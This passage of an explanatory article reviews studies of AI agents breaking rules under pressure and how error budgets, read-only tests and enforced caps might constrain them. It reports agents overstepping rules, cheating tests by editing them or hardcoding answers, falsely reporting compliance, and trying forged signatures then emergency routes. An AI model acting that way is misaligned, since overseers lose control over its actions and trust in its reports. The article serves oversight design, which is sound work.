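|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure violated document rules, the text of the rule had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases. In a sample of these runs, 89% of the agents had also written the rule down in their reasoning before they broke it. The agents usually justified the violation by saying that the user wanted the task done.

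Individual models varied widely around these averages. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Still, all 12 models broke rules more often when they were in a document than when they were in an instruction. Lee and colleagues didn't test any proprietary models, so the rates may be quite different for the models that did best in Gray Swan's tests.

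Pressure to finish had the largest effect on document rules that made a change wait for approval, a review or a permitted time, raising their violation rate by 22 percentage points. These are the rules most like a freeze. Across all the tasks, half of the violations that pressure added happened before the agent received any reminder, when the only pressure was the opening instruction to see the task through.

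In the violations the researchers examined closely, agents most often used an emergency option after the normal route was blocked. Error budget policies usually contain such an option. Thurgood's, for instance, allows fixes for the highest-priority problems during a freeze, and an agent could describe a cost-cutting change as such a fix. An operator should therefore put the freeze in the agent's instructions and let people decide on emergency exceptions.

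The wording of an instruction can greatly change how often an agent cheats, at least on simple tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming problems with automatic tests and altered the tests to contradict the written description. An agent that follows the description will fail, so any agent that passes has cheated. On short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded instruction and 1% of the time with a strict one that told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. The same change reduced the rate for another OpenAI model, o3, from more than 85% to 33%.

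Strict wording helped much less on larger tasks involving many files. GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. These are 2025 models, and their successors may follow such instructions better. But running a live service is more like the larger tasks than the short ones, so an operator shouldn't rely on results from a simple test.

Giving agents an acceptable way to give up was more effective. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for a person's help. On the larger tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Letting agents try again after a failed test raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

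The cost-cutting agent could similarly have the option to report that it can't save any more within the budget. Managers would have to accept that answer, because telling the agent to keep trying would recreate the pressure that led to more violations in both experiments.

### What agents report afterwards

An error budget also depends on an accurate count of failures, and agents often misreport what they did. Lee and colleagues examined the final reports from 178 runs in which an agent had broken a rule under pressure. In 60 of them, about a third, the agent claimed to have complied. In 67, it disclosed the violation, often with a justification. In most of the rest, the agent described the action without mentioning that it broke a rule.

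The models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose their violations least. In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, and the update went to 6,412 email subscribers. The agent's report listed the update as a draft still awaiting approval.

AISI got similar results by asking models directly. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

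This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models rated most of their own violations as unethical. The results may differ because of how the researchers asked. Li and colleagues started a separate conversation and gave the model a complete record of the run and a scale for judging it. A company that uses AI to look for uncounted errors should probably do the same, and treat the agent's own report only as a lead to investigate.

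### Limits that software enforces

Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting agents' access to the tests. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks because they couldn't see what was failing. When they let agents read the tests but not change them, ordinary performance recovered. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by changing the tests, but less well for models that had other ways to cheat, such as writing a program that gave the expected answer only in the cases tested.

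A monitor that the cost-cutting agent can read but not change would have the same strengths and weaknesses. The agent could plan around its remaining error budget and couldn't delete errors from the count, but it could still return incomplete pages just inside the time limit.

An agent may also try another route when one is blocked. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, an agent needed a missing signature to release 14 orders. It tried to sign as someone with the authority, but the software rejected the signature. The agent then released the orders through an emergency option, which the software accepted.

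The most encouraging evidence for an enforced budget comes from *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, the study described earlier. Its agents played the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. Deliveries typically take two weeks.

The cap on each agent's spending reduced total costs by 25% for agents running on GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for the small model that already played well. A cap therefore seems most useful for agents that make large mistakes. It also doesn't rely on agents following rules. Two models in the study, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

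The cap made results more consistent, but a company would still need to monitor the agents. For Llama 4 Maverick, the typical variation between identical runs fell from 46% of the average cost to 37%. Without a cap, the worst of GPT-5 mini's 30 runs cost more than twice the model's average. The researchers also tried asking a model for the same decision 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but its orders remained just as erratic. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from how the model makes decisions, so averaging out random variation doesn't fix it.

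The supply-chain agents were trying to keep costs low, and ordering too much raised costs, so the cap helped them meet that goal. An error budget, by contrast, stops the cost-cutting agent from doing something that would improve its score. The supply-chain results show that an enforced limit can prevent expensive mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that would benefit from getting around the limit.

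### Would an agent overspend an error budget?

None of these experiments gave an agent an error budget. Most rules in the tests forbid an action outright, and the supply-chain cap limits money. Lamb and colleagues gave their agents explicit budgets, but only for the agents' own computing.

The prediction that an agent will use its whole error budget therefore rests on the mathematics of optimization rather than observations of language models. The evidence on splitting large actions into small ones comes from simulations in which researchers programmed the attackers to do it. Language models do break limits and misreport it, but an error budget could change how often they do so. An agent that is allowed some risks has less reason to break the rules early in a budget window. But it could also come to treat errors as acceptable in general and keep making them after the budget runs out.

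A company could find out by putting the agent in the running example through simulated 28-day windows, starting some with most of the budget already used, and counting the lean days the agent chooses after the budget has run out. In some windows the freeze would appear only in the agent's instructions, and in others software would enforce it. The company would also compare the agent's report on each window with the simulator's count of errors. If the agent never exceeded the budget in 300 windows under written instructions alone, the company could be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 1% of windows like those.
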